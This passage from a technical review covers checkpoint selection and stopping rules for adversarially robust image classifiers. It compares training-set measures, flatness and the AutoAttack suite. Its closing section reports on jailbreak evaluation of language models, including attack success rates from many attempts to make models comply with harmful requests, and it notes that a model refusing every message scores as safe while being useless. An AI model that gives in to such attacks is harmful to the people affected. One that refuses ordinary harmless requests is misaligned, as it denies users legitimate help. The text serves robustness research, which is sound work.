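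Zhang and colleagues averaged this quantity over 1,000 training images and stopped training when a smoothed version had not improved for 10 epochs. They tested this rule on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several networks and optimizers, after randomly shuffling 10% or 20% of the labels. The stopping points were generally close to those chosen by test accuracy, with exceptions such as one run that stopped around epoch 100 instead of 40. The resulting test errors were always close. The measure also followed test accuracy on training sets of 2,000 to 6,000 images, where setting aside a hold-out set does the most harm. It did not reliably rank very different kinds of network.

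The tests of optimization variance all used ordinary training. In adversarial training, the drop in the learning rate would distort the measure. Its numerator grows with the square of the update size, so dividing the learning rate by 10 cuts the measure by a factor of about 100, whatever happens to robustness. Computing u_B at a fixed reference rate throughout the run would avoid this. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when comparing networks of different widths. They computed every update with plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.001.

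Bonet and colleagues imitate a hold-out set by leaving out one training image at a time. Their method uses the last layer before the classifier, whose outputs are divided into groups called channels. For each channel, it predicts the left-out image's label from the labels of the training images with the most similar values. The share of wrong predictions estimates the error on new images. When a channel's error has not improved for a set number of checks, the method freezes that channel's weights. Training ends when every channel is frozen.

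On two CIFAR-10 classes, planes and ships, this method gave higher test accuracy than holding out 20% of the images, including with only 1,000 labelled images. The network was small, with five channels per layer, and training again involved no attacks. Finding neighbours for every image and channel takes a lot of computation, but checking only every 10 epochs made the method nearly as fast as holding out images.

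The network has already trained on every image, so leaving one out of the vote doesn't remove its influence on the network. After many epochs of adversarial training, attacked images of the same class may lie close together because the model has fitted each of them, and the estimated error would then be too low. A neighbour vote on unattacked images would take less computation but would measure clean accuracy.

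### Measures of the gap in 1,344 models

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues tested training-set measures under adversarial training. They trained 1,344 models on CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The models covered combinations of three networks, four training methods (ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART), one or ten attack steps and four batch sizes. They also switched adversarial weight perturbation, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping on or off. For each model, they computed 17 measures on the training images, eight of them also on attacked images, and compared them with the gap G under ten-step PGD.

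The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some models withstood the attack on every training image but on at most 65% of the test images. All the runs were scheduled for 200 epochs, with tenfold drops in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Training length therefore varied only through early stopping, and the study didn't compare learning rates.

Kim and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares models two at a time. Let C be the number of pairs in which the model with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and let O be the number in which it has the smaller gap. With n models and no ties,

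$$\tau=\frac{C-O}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The result is 1 if the measure and the gap rank all the models in the same order, and −1 if the orders are exactly opposite. These four models are invented:

| Model | Loss on attacked training images | R_train | G | R_new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 46% | 6 points | 40% |
| B | 0.9 | 63% | 13 points | 50% |
| C | 0.6 | 64% | 12 points | 52% |
| D | 0.2 | 90% | 45 points | 45% |

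There are six pairs. B has both a higher loss and a larger gap than C. In the other five pairs, the model with the higher loss has the smaller gap, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

For the real models, the average loss on training images attacked with PGD correlated with the gap at −0.78, among the strongest of any measure. If there were no ties, this would mean the model with the lower loss had the larger gap in 89% of pairs. The correlation was still −0.76 when Kim and colleagues kept only models with a loss of at most 1.5, which excluded those with little or no robustness.

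Part of this correlation follows from the definition of the gap. A low loss on attacked training images usually goes with a high R_train, which makes G larger for any given R_new. A model that reaches 100% on the training images and at most 65% on new ones has a gap of at least 35 points. Since a developer can compute R_train directly, the loss adds less information than a correlation of −0.78 suggests.

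The input-gradient norm added some information beyond the loss. It is the average length of ∇ₓℓ on unattacked training images, and it measures how steeply the loss changes with the pixels. Kim and colleagues grouped models into bands of PGD loss 0.1 wide. Within these bands, the norm had an average correlation of −0.35 with the gap, the strongest of all the measures, compared with −0.12 for the loss itself.

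The negative sign means that models with larger input gradients had smaller gaps, even though a robust model should react little to changes in its pixels. A likely reason is that an almost perfectly fitted image has a loss close to zero and a tiny gradient, so very small gradients can be a sign of overfitting. The gradient norm and the PGD loss also tracked the gap in more than 100 published models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

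### A small gap can mean low robust accuracy

A measure that predicts the gap may not predict robust accuracy. In the invented example, A has the smallest gap but also the lowest robust accuracy on new images, because it resists few attacks even on its training images. An untrained model would also have almost no gap.

In their appendix, Kim and colleagues give correlations with robust accuracy on the test images as well:

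| Measure on training images | Correlation with the gap | Correlation with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under PGD | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Average probability margin under PGD | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. Models with a lower PGD loss tended to have a larger gap but also higher robust accuracy. Choosing models for their small gaps would therefore tend to favor less robust ones.

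This happens partly because the collection includes models that were never robust. Judging from the combinations of settings, 192 of the 1,344 models had ordinary training. Such models fail under attack on both training and test images, so they have a high loss, a gap near zero and almost no robust accuracy.

Among models with a PGD loss of at most 1.5, a linear formula based on the loss and the input-gradient norm explained 91% of the variance in the gap, while one fitted to robust test accuracy explained only 9%. There could still be a useful relationship with accuracy, because a straight line fits badly if accuracy is highest at an intermediate loss, as in the four-model example.

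A better use of the measures would be to predict the gap and subtract it from R_train. The fitted formula, in percentage points, was

$$G\approx 57.32-23.87\,\ell_{\text{PGD}}-514.11\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|$$

For a checkpoint with a PGD loss of 0.70 and an input-gradient norm of 0.03, the predicted gap is 25.2 points. If R_train is 75%, the estimate of R_new is about 50%. Although the formula explains 91% of the variance, its typical error would be 4.5 points if the gaps had a standard deviation of 15 points. That is more than half of what Rice and colleagues lost by training to the end on CIFAR-10. The coefficients also come from CIFAR-10 models trained on a single schedule, and a developer can't refit them without held-out images.

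Comparing models that differed only in early stopping comes closest to the problem of choosing a stopping point. Among these models, PGD loss on the training set had an average correlation of −0.57 with robust test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.51. The model with the lower training loss was therefore usually more robust on the test images, which is the opposite of what robust overfitting would produce.

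One-step training may explain some of this, since after a collapse the last checkpoint is worse than an earlier one in both PGD loss and robustness. Extra data may also contribute, since a model with more data can keep gaining robustness for longer as its training loss falls. The average mixes these cases with ordinary ten-step runs, so it gives a developer little guidance about any one of them.

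### Stopping at a chosen training loss

Kim and colleagues found high robust test accuracy at PGD losses of about 0.5 to 1.0 on the training images. Below that range, reducing the training loss further seemed to harm robustness on new images. This suggests stopping, or choosing an earlier checkpoint, once the training loss under PGD falls below 0.5. The rule requires very little computation because training already computes a running version of this loss, though a separate measurement at fixed weights is cleaner.

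On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the range is a reasonable warning sign. A final PGD loss of 0.1 would be good evidence that training had gone on too long. The range is less useful for choosing an exact checkpoint, because a run may spend many epochs between a loss of 1.0 (a typical probability of 37% for the correct label) and a loss of 0.5 (61%). The range also comes from a scatter plot of finished models. It shows where the most robust models lie, but other models in the same range may be much less robust.

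The numbers don't carry over to datasets with other numbers of classes. A model that gives every class the same probability has a loss equal to the natural logarithm of the number of classes:

| Classes | Loss from equal probabilities |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 |

With two classes, a model that has learned nothing already has a training loss in the range of 0.5 to 1.0. With 100 classes, the best checkpoint may come at a much higher loss. On CIFAR-100, Rice and colleagues' best model withstood attacks on only 28% of test images, so a training loss of 1.0 could mean that overfitting was already far advanced.

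Scaling the range by these logarithms would give 1.0 to 2.0 for 100 classes, but this is only a guess, because it ignores how hard the images are, how many labels are wrong and how strong the attack is. Even on CIFAR-10, raising the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 makes the training images harder to classify, so the best checkpoint would probably have a higher loss. A fixed loss threshold is therefore an unreliable stopping rule on a new dataset. It is most defensible on data very similar to CIFAR-10, with the same number of classes, threat model and training loss.

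### The dispute over flatness

Xu and Zhang's theory links robust overfitting to growing curvature, which suggests stopping when the loss becomes sharply curved around the current weights. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, provide the strongest evidence for this idea. They define average-case flatness as

$$F=\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[L_{\text{rob}}(\theta+\nu)\big]-L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)$$

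Here L_rob is the average loss under attack, and ν is a random change to the weights, limited in each layer to half the size of that layer's weights. The attack runs again after every change. If F is low, the loss hardly rises when the weights change, and the model lies in a flat region. In practice, F is averaged over ten random changes.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, lowering the learning rate at epochs 60, 90 and 120. The best model came at epoch 60, after which robust test loss and F both rose. Across all their models, which covered many training methods and settings, F had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss. A worst-case version of F, which uses a much smaller change to the weights but one chosen to do the most harm, had a correlation of only 0.54.

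Stutz and colleagues computed F mainly on test images, which a developer without test images could not do. But they found that F computed on training images was still a good predictor of robustness on test images.

They measured changes relative to the size of the weights because raw curvature can be misleading. Their standard model had a maximum curvature of 1,990. Scaling its weights up reduced this to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, but neither affected its robustness. A fixed limit on raw curvature would therefore treat equally robust models differently. Comparing raw curvature within a single run is safer, but the size of the weights can also change during training.

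Kim and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They computed the same average-case measure on training images and found a correlation of −0.36 with the gap, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. A different measure, the rise in loss after one small harmful step in the weights, had almost no correlation with the gap (−0.07). Among models trained without early stopping and with a PGD loss of at most 1.5, those that were flat by this measure had large gaps.

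Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers were predicting different quantities. The correlation of 0.85 is with robust loss on test images, whereas Kim and colleagues' main results concern the gap in accuracy. Their appendix also compares average-case flatness with robust accuracy on test images. The correlation there is −0.42, so flatter models tended to be more robust, in agreement with Stutz and colleagues.

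This doesn't remove the conflict entirely, because Stutz and colleagues also found smaller gaps in flatter models. They measured the gap in loss, which can grow without changing the gap in accuracy when a model becomes more confident in answers that were already wrong. The studies also used different sets of models. When Kim and colleagues kept only models with a PGD loss of at most 1.5, the correlation between average-case flatness and the gap weakened from −0.36 to −0.15.

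Overfitting may also make a model look flat on its own training images. If it fits them almost perfectly, their loss and gradients are close to zero, and a small step in the weights barely changes the loss. This could explain why models with large gaps looked flat in some of Kim and colleagues' comparisons. The much larger random changes that Stutz and colleagues used may be less affected, since they move the weights well away from the fitted point.

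The rise in F during a single run is more relevant to choosing a checkpoint than correlations across hundreds of finished models. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest F would still be a mistake, because an untrained model can look very flat. Its predictions are at chance level, and random changes to its weights leave them there. A developer would have to wait for the first learning-rate drop and then look for a sustained rise in F, but neither study provides a tested threshold for that rise.

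Flatness can also mislead when the candidates use different networks. Replacing the network's activation function with SiLU raised F from 1.21 to 1.71, yet the final model was slightly more robust than the standard one. With ten random changes, ten-step PGD and 1,000 training images, measuring flatness takes about 110,000 gradient computations, or 20% of an epoch of ten-step training on CIFAR-10.

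### Comparing learning rates

A measure that is useful within one run may still be unreliable for comparing runs with different learning rates. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) call many measures of generalization fragile, because small changes to training can alter them drastically while barely affecting test error. Their experiments used ordinary training but varied the learning rate and optimizer, which Kim and colleagues' study largely left fixed.

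One of Zhang and Louis's main examples is the path norm, which sums the products of squared weights along every path through a network. They trained ResNet-50 models on Fashion-MNIST with training sets of different sizes. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. When they lowered Adam's rate to 0.001, the path norm was between 100,000 and 1,000,000 on small training sets and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the set grew. The test errors were similar throughout.

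Among adversarially trained models with a PGD loss of at most 1.5, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between the path norm and the gap. All those models used SGD with the same initial learning rate and the same drops, so the result doesn't show that the path norm is useful for comparing learning rates.

The path norm also changes with training time. Zhang and Louis tracked it after the model had classified every training image correctly. It slowly declined with SGD but kept rising with Adam at the same learning rate. A rule that stopped training when the path norm rose would therefore behave differently with the two optimizers, even when the models performed about equally well on new data.

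They also proved that two different training procedures can produce identical predictions at every step if multiplying the network's weights by a constant doesn't change its predictions. One procedure uses a fixed learning rate and a fixed weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. The other raises the learning rate exponentially and adjusts the weight decay to match. The second procedure makes the weights much larger, so any measure that depends on their absolute size grows enormously even though the classifier is the same.

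PGD loss and input-gradient norm depend only on the model's outputs and how they respond to the pixels, so they would be identical in those two procedures. Both still vary with the model's confidence. Suppose a two-class model's output for the correct class exceeds the other by 1 on an attacked image, giving a loss of 0.31. Doubling both outputs lowers the loss to 0.13 without changing the predicted class. If one learning rate produces more confident models than another, their training losses can differ even when the models withstand attacks on the same images. A loss of 0.5 may then correspond to different stages of overfitting at the two learning rates.

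## Fixed attack suites as a guide to selection

Counting the images that withstand an attack, instead of measuring the loss, largely removes the effect of a model's confidence, but a weak attack makes the count too high. A fixed attack suite is a set of attacks whose settings stay the same for every model. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced one such suite for image classifiers, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Accuracy under AutoAttack is still the main figure in robustness benchmarks, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

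### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack runs these attacks in order:

1. APGD-CE is an automatic version of PGD that takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
2. Targeted APGD works the same way with a different loss. It tries to turn the model's answer into each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. It succeeds if that change lies within the threat model.
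4. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's outputs but not its gradients, and it makes up to 5,000 tries.

A poorly chosen step size weakens ordinary PGD. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, twice the limit on the change to each pixel, and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best change found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. Halving lets the attack search widely at first and then refine the result.

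The second attack uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's outputs. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the output for the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest outputs. If a model outputs 10 for the correct class and 4 and 2 for two others, the DLR is −6/8 = −0.75. Multiplying all the outputs by 100 leaves the DLR unchanged but changes the cross-entropy. With outputs of 1,000, 400 and 200, the probabilities of the wrong classes are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero, so PGD can't use it to find an attack, although the model is no more robust than before.

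The suite takes the worst case for each image. Let r_k(xᵢ) be 1 if the model still classifies image xᵢ correctly after attack k, and 0 if it doesn't. Robust accuracy under the suite is

$$R_{\text{suite}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_k r_k(x_i)$$

An image counts as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes running each attack only on the images that withstood the earlier ones, which saves time.

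These are Croce and Hein's results for four published CIFAR-10 models, each labeled with the names of the researchers who introduced it. The limit on the change to each pixel was 8/255 or very slightly less.

| Model | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% | 58% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
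| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |

On the first model, which had ordinary adversarial training, targeted APGD alone gives almost the same figure as the whole suite. Atzmon and colleagues' model has the vanishing gradients described above, so APGD-CE overstates its robust accuracy by 39 points. On Xiao and colleagues' model, FAB breaks no images and leaves accuracy at 79.28%, but Square Attack is very effective. The whole suite lowers accuracy to 18.50%, further than any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

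### Frozen settings

A fixed attack suite tests every model with the same settings, which makes the results comparable. In the original papers, Zhang and Xu's model had a robust accuracy about 11 points higher than Rice and colleagues', but under AutoAttack it is 17 points lower. Croce and Hein tested 49 models and found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one, with a difference of more than 10 points for 13 of them.

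Frozen settings also protect developers from mistakes in tuning an attack on their own model, such as settling for a step size that overstates the model's robustness. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so developers can't favour one checkpoint by attacking it less carefully than the others.

However, the suite can't adjust to an unusual model. For models with random outputs, Croce and Hein had to change it by averaging over repeated computations and leaving out FAB. The targeted attack also needs at least four classes, as *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* notes, so the standard suite can't run unchanged on a two-class problem. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

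### A stronger attack on the same images

A stronger attack doesn't make training images a substitute for held-out ones, and Stutz and colleagues provide figures that show how far short it falls. They attacked 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images, once with 20-step PGD and ten restarts and once with AutoAttack. These are the robust errors of four of their CIFAR-10 models at the end of training:

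| Model | Training, PGD | Training, AutoAttack | Test, PGD | Test, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 28.1% | 31.8% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 8.5% | 10.7% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| The same with GELU activation | 2.7% | 3.2% | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| Extra images without human labels | 38.6% | 43.2% | 45.9% | 48.9% |

For the model trained with weight perturbation, replacing PGD with the stronger AutoAttack raises the training error by 3.7 points, from 28.1% to 31.8%. The test error under AutoAttack is 55.0%, which is 23.2 points higher than the training error. With plain adversarial training, switching to AutoAttack raises the training error by 2.2 points, and the test error is 52.1 points higher than the training error.

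Of the four models, the one with GELU, a smooth activation function, has the lowest training error under AutoAttack, so selecting by that error would choose it. This model fails on 61.1% of the test images. The model trained with extra images has the highest training error but the lowest test error.

The same study shows what this means for training length. One group of models used a cyclic learning rate that ran between 0.2 and 0, with 30 epochs per cycle:

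| Epochs | Training, PGD | Training, AutoAttack | Test, PGD | Test, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.5% | 43.5% | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 32.3% | 35.4% | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| 90 | 26.9% | 30.6% | 53.1% | 55.2% |
| 120 | 23.1% | 26.0% | 55.2% | 56.9% |

Both attacks favour 120 epochs on the training images and 60 on the test images, so the choice of attack makes no difference. Selecting on the test images instead of the training images halves the training time and lowers the error under AutoAttack by 3.3 points. With only 1,000 test images, the 1.6-point difference between 60 and 90 epochs could be chance, but a developer looking only at the training columns would have no reason to stop before 120.

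Learning rates give a similar result. For initial rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the final training error under AutoAttack was 10.7%, 11.5% and 12.4%, which slightly favours 0.05. On test images, the final errors were 62.8%, 61.9% and 59.7%, so 0.05 was the worst. With early stopping, the test errors were 54.6%, 54.2% and 56.6%, so 0.2 was the worst. The best learning rate therefore depends on when training stops, and attacking the training images with AutoAttack does not show which rate to use or when to stop.

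Holding the learning rate at 0.05 gave a training error of 37.8% and a test error of 62.9%. Plain adversarial training with drops in the rate had almost the same test error, 62.8%, but a training error 27 points lower. A developer who saw only the training figures would think the drops had made the model much more robust.

### Failures that show on training images

AutoAttack on training images is still useful for finding failures that affect both training and unseen images, such as catastrophic overfitting. Ten-step PGD can understate a collapse, as it did for one of Jia and colleagues' models. A developer who is unsure about a PGD result on the training set can resolve the doubt by running AutoAttack on a few hundred training images.

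A developer can also check for gradient masking by attacking the same training images with PGD and with the whole suite and comparing the results. In the first table of Stutz and colleagues' study, the two results differ by at most 4.6 points on training images. A difference like the 39 points for Atzmon and colleagues' model would be a clear warning.

This comparison doesn't reveal robust overfitting, because the model does withstand strong attacks on the images it has fitted. AutoAttack also can't replace PGD in stopping rules based on the training loss, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it, without maximizing the loss. Stutz and colleagues therefore used PGD to measure loss and AutoAttack only to count errors.

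If a developer runs the suite on test images and picks the checkpoint with the best score, those images become a hold-out set, even though the attack is fixed. Stutz and colleagues trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, chose checkpoints using the last 500 test images, and reported results on the first 1,000, so no image served both purposes. Yan and colleagues chose checkpoints on a small validation subset and reported results on the full test set, and they warn that this may have introduced selection bias.

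### Cheap attacks in place of the full suite

AutoAttack takes too long to run after every epoch. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) adds its attacks one at a time to measure how much each contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows results for two 18-layer models, one trained adversarially on extra generated images and one that relies on obscured gradients. A pass is one forward or backward computation through the network.

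| Attacks | Success, adversarially trained | Passes per image | Seconds | Success, obscured gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 38.8% | 186 | 20 | 64.3% |
| + targeted APGD | 41.4% | 1,260 | 139 | 75.6% |
| + FAB | 41.4% | 2,859 | 308 | 75.6% |
| + Square | 41.4% | 5,792 | 548 | 86.5% |

On the adversarially trained model, the last two attacks quadrupled the running time and broke no further images. On the other model, Square Attack added 11 points to the attack success rate. The full suite therefore guards against obscured gradients, but for ordinary adversarial training the first two attacks give nearly the same result.

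An epoch of ten-step training on CIFAR-10 takes 1.1 million passes. Running the full suite on 1,000 images takes 5.8 million passes, about as many as five epochs. Running it on 200 checkpoints would take 30 hours on the hardware that Melis and colleagues used, compared with a little over an hour for APGD-CE alone.

The saving is only worthwhile if the faster attack ranks the candidates as AutoAttack would. For checkpoints from one run of adversarial training, the evidence is fairly good. Stutz and colleagues picked checkpoints with seven-step PGD. For plain adversarial training, the chosen checkpoint had a test error of 52.3% under 20-step PGD and 54.6% under AutoAttack. The final model's errors were 61.0% and 62.8%, more than 8 points higher under both attacks. The best length in the cyclic runs was also the same under both attacks.

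One-step training methods also rank similarly under different attacks. *Make Some Noise* (2022) compared several of them and found the same pattern under AutoAttack as under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Robust accuracy can still differ a good deal between attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a one-step method with 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. An attack that needs less compute can be good enough for picking a checkpoint but a poor basis for the final reported accuracy.

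Across training methods, the agreement weakens. These are Stutz and colleagues' test errors for early-stopped models:

| Training method | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MART | 49.2% | 54.7% |
| TRADES | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| PGD that stops three steps after the model's answer changes | 51.3% | 58.8% |
| Plain adversarial training | 52.3% | 54.6% |

MART ranks first under PGD and TRADES ranks first under AutoAttack, though the differences are small for 1,000 images. The ranking changes more clearly for the third method, which stops its training attack early so that the altered images are less extreme. It scores 1 point higher than plain adversarial training under PGD but 4.2 points lower under AutoAttack.

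Stutz and colleagues also tested eight published models. The rankings by PGD and by AutoAttack have a Kendall correlation of 0.64, with five of the 28 pairs changing order. The model with the lowest error under PGD drops to fourth under AutoAttack. The disagreement is more severe in Brooks and colleagues' results with margin losses, where their best model under APGD-CE had almost no robustness to AutoAttack.

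*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher agreement between attacks. The study covers 6,466 network designs, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs on the same schedule. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.998 between the designs' rankings under FGSM and 20-step PGD. It was only 0.487 in an earlier benchmark of the same designs with ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore seems to make the results of weak and stronger attacks much more consistent.

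These correlations don't show that FGSM can be used to choose a stopping point, because training length never varied among Wu and colleagues' designs. The designs did vary widely in quality, from about 40% to 70% accuracy under FGSM at the smaller of two perturbation limits, and good designs did well on every measure. Even accuracy on unattacked images, a poor guide to checkpoints, ranked the designs almost as well as FGSM did, with a correlation of 0.985 with PGD. The correlations also don't include AutoAttack.

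A very strong suite can be a worse guide when all the candidates are weak, because it breaks almost all of them and leaves few differences to rank them by. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many kinds of image classifier and used FGSM and PGD for its main results, because AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy.

A developer with held-out images can reasonably compromise by running PGD or APGD-CE at every checkpoint and the full suite only on a shortlist. The shortlist should include the last checkpoint and the best few from each training method, because faster attacks most often give wrong results in comparisons between methods.

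### Several kinds of attack at once

AutoAttack takes the worst case over four attacks, but all four work within one threat model at a time. A model may also face other kinds of perturbation, so union accuracy extends the worst-case rule across them, counting an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every kind of attack.

Yan and colleagues measured it for three limits. Besides the limit of 8/255 per pixel (ℓ∞) and the ℓ₂ limit, they used ℓ₁, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. An ℓ₁ attacker can change a few pixels drastically. These are results for the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10:

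| Training attacks | Optimizer and checkpoint | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | SGD, best | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ | SGD, best | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |
| ℓ∞ | Muon, best | 43.86% | 58.58% | 10.16% | 10.16% |
| ℓ∞ | Muon, last | 43.68% | 60.84% | 6.00% | 6.00% |

Someone who tested only the ℓ∞ limit would prefer the first model, which scores 5 points higher than the second. If ℓ₁ attacks matter, the second is far better, with a union accuracy of 40.37% compared with 8.05% for the first.

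The last two rows show the best and last checkpoints of one training run. From the best to the last, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell by only 0.18 points and accuracy under ℓ₂ attacks rose, but accuracy under ℓ₁ attacks fell from 10.16% to 6.00%. Yan and colleagues selected the best checkpoint by ℓ∞ accuracy, so ℓ₁ accuracy could not affect the choice. Selecting by union accuracy would take the weakest kind of robustness into account, but it requires running every kind of attack at each checkpoint.

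Averaging the three accuracies would be less strict than using the union. The first model in the table averages 37% despite failing on almost every image under ℓ₁. The union is the better guide when the attacker can choose the kind of attack for each image.

Developers may also learn of a new kind of attack after training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on one attack for 100 epochs, then for another 10 when a new attack appears. Adversarial training gave poor robustness to attacks not used in training, and the extra training on a new attack reduced robustness to the old one. Stopping when accuracy under the new attack peaks could therefore leave the model weaker against the old one, so developers have to track accuracy under both attacks.

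They also prove a limit on how much a model's robust loss can differ between two attacks. Let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the furthest that each attack can move the model's outputs for image x. With high probability,

$$L_1-L_2\;\le\; M\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

L₁ and L₂ are the average losses under the two attacks, M limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs, and D shrinks as the number of images n grows. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on these distances to the training loss. The penalty raised union accuracy across ℓ₂ attacks, small spatial distortions and colour changes by 5.48 points.

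The distances d₁ and d₂ don't depend on labels, so one could compute them on new, unlabelled images. But the result requires images drawn independently of the model, so it doesn't cover training images. After many epochs, the model's outputs may move very little on images it has fitted and much more on new ones. The bound also limits only the difference between two losses, so estimating either loss still requires labelled images.

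### Attacks outside the suite

Even within a single threat model, a high rank under AutoAttack doesn't guarantee a high rank under other attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested robust models with black-box attacks, which don't use the target model's internal workings. Robustness to AutoAttack and robustness to these attacks rose together at first, but not among the four best models, on which AutoAttack succeeded 25.48% to 27.14% of the time. The top-ranked model did worse against black-box attacks than the other three. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and many black-box attacks prepare their images on ordinary networks.

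An adaptive attacker designs an attack for the particular model. A fixed suite can overstate robustness to such an attacker, because its designers chose the attacks before they knew the model. The overstatement can grow when a developer tries many training methods and keeps whichever scores highest, because part of the winning score may come from a quirk that defeats those particular attacks. Testing on new images doesn't remove this risk, but it is smaller when choosing among checkpoints of one ordinary training run, which differ less from one another.

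### Language models

Developers often test a language model's robustness with a fixed list of harmful requests and a fixed set of attacks meant to make the model comply. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attempt produces a harmful answer. Such a list is easier to obtain than held-out images because every request has the same correct response, a refusal, so nobody has to label the requests one by one.

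The attacks themselves take far more computation. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, combined six methods that together made 727 attempts per request. They tested 33 open models on 300 harmful requests, which took more than 7 million attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if two separate classifiers judged the answer harmful. On one H100 chip, the full set took about 29 minutes per request, or six days for all 300.

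They then asked whether faster tests would rank the models the same way. The simplest was to send each harmful request unchanged and see whether the model complied, which takes about a second. Across six model families, this ranked the models almost as the full set did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Two fast attacks that need extra access to the model had correlations of 0.79 and 0.90.

The direct test is much better at ranking models than at measuring their robustness. Its success rate was generally below 5%, except for models that the full set of attacks broke almost every time. A developer who relied on this rate to judge safety would greatly overestimate how safe the model was.

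The direct test also needs enough requests. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests when asked directly. With 50 requests, there is a 61% chance of seeing no harmful answer, which would make the model look the same as one that never complies. With 300 requests, the chance falls to 5%. More robust models will require more requests. Beyer and colleagues found that the direct test ranked models better than the two low-compute attacks with 50 or more requests, but not with fewer.

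In one experiment on training length, Beyer and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for between 1 and 300 steps with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. The success rates of all three low-compute tests generally rose and fell with that of the full set. A developer could use one of these tests to narrow down the number of steps, then run the compute-intensive attacks on only a few candidates. All 33 models had fewer than about 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and Beyer and colleagues say the results need checking on other model sizes and attacks.

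The experiment didn't compare learning rates, so the best number of steps may be different at another rate.

The list doesn't work as held-out data if training used the same requests or close paraphrases of them, because a low attack success rate may then only show that the model has learned to refuse those requests. The same problem arises when an image classifier is attacked on its training images, and adding stronger attacks to the set doesn't fix it. Requests on subjects missing from the training data give a better estimate. Once the developer has used them to choose a checkpoint, the final result has to be measured on different requests.

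A low attack success rate can also come from a model that refuses too much. A model that answers every message with a refusal has a success rate of zero and is useless. Beyer and colleagues compared only attack success, so their rankings don't penalize such a model. To detect this, a developer needs a second list of harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. These invented figures show why both lists matter:

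| Training steps | Harmful requests answered under attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 3% |
| 150 | 12% | 6% |
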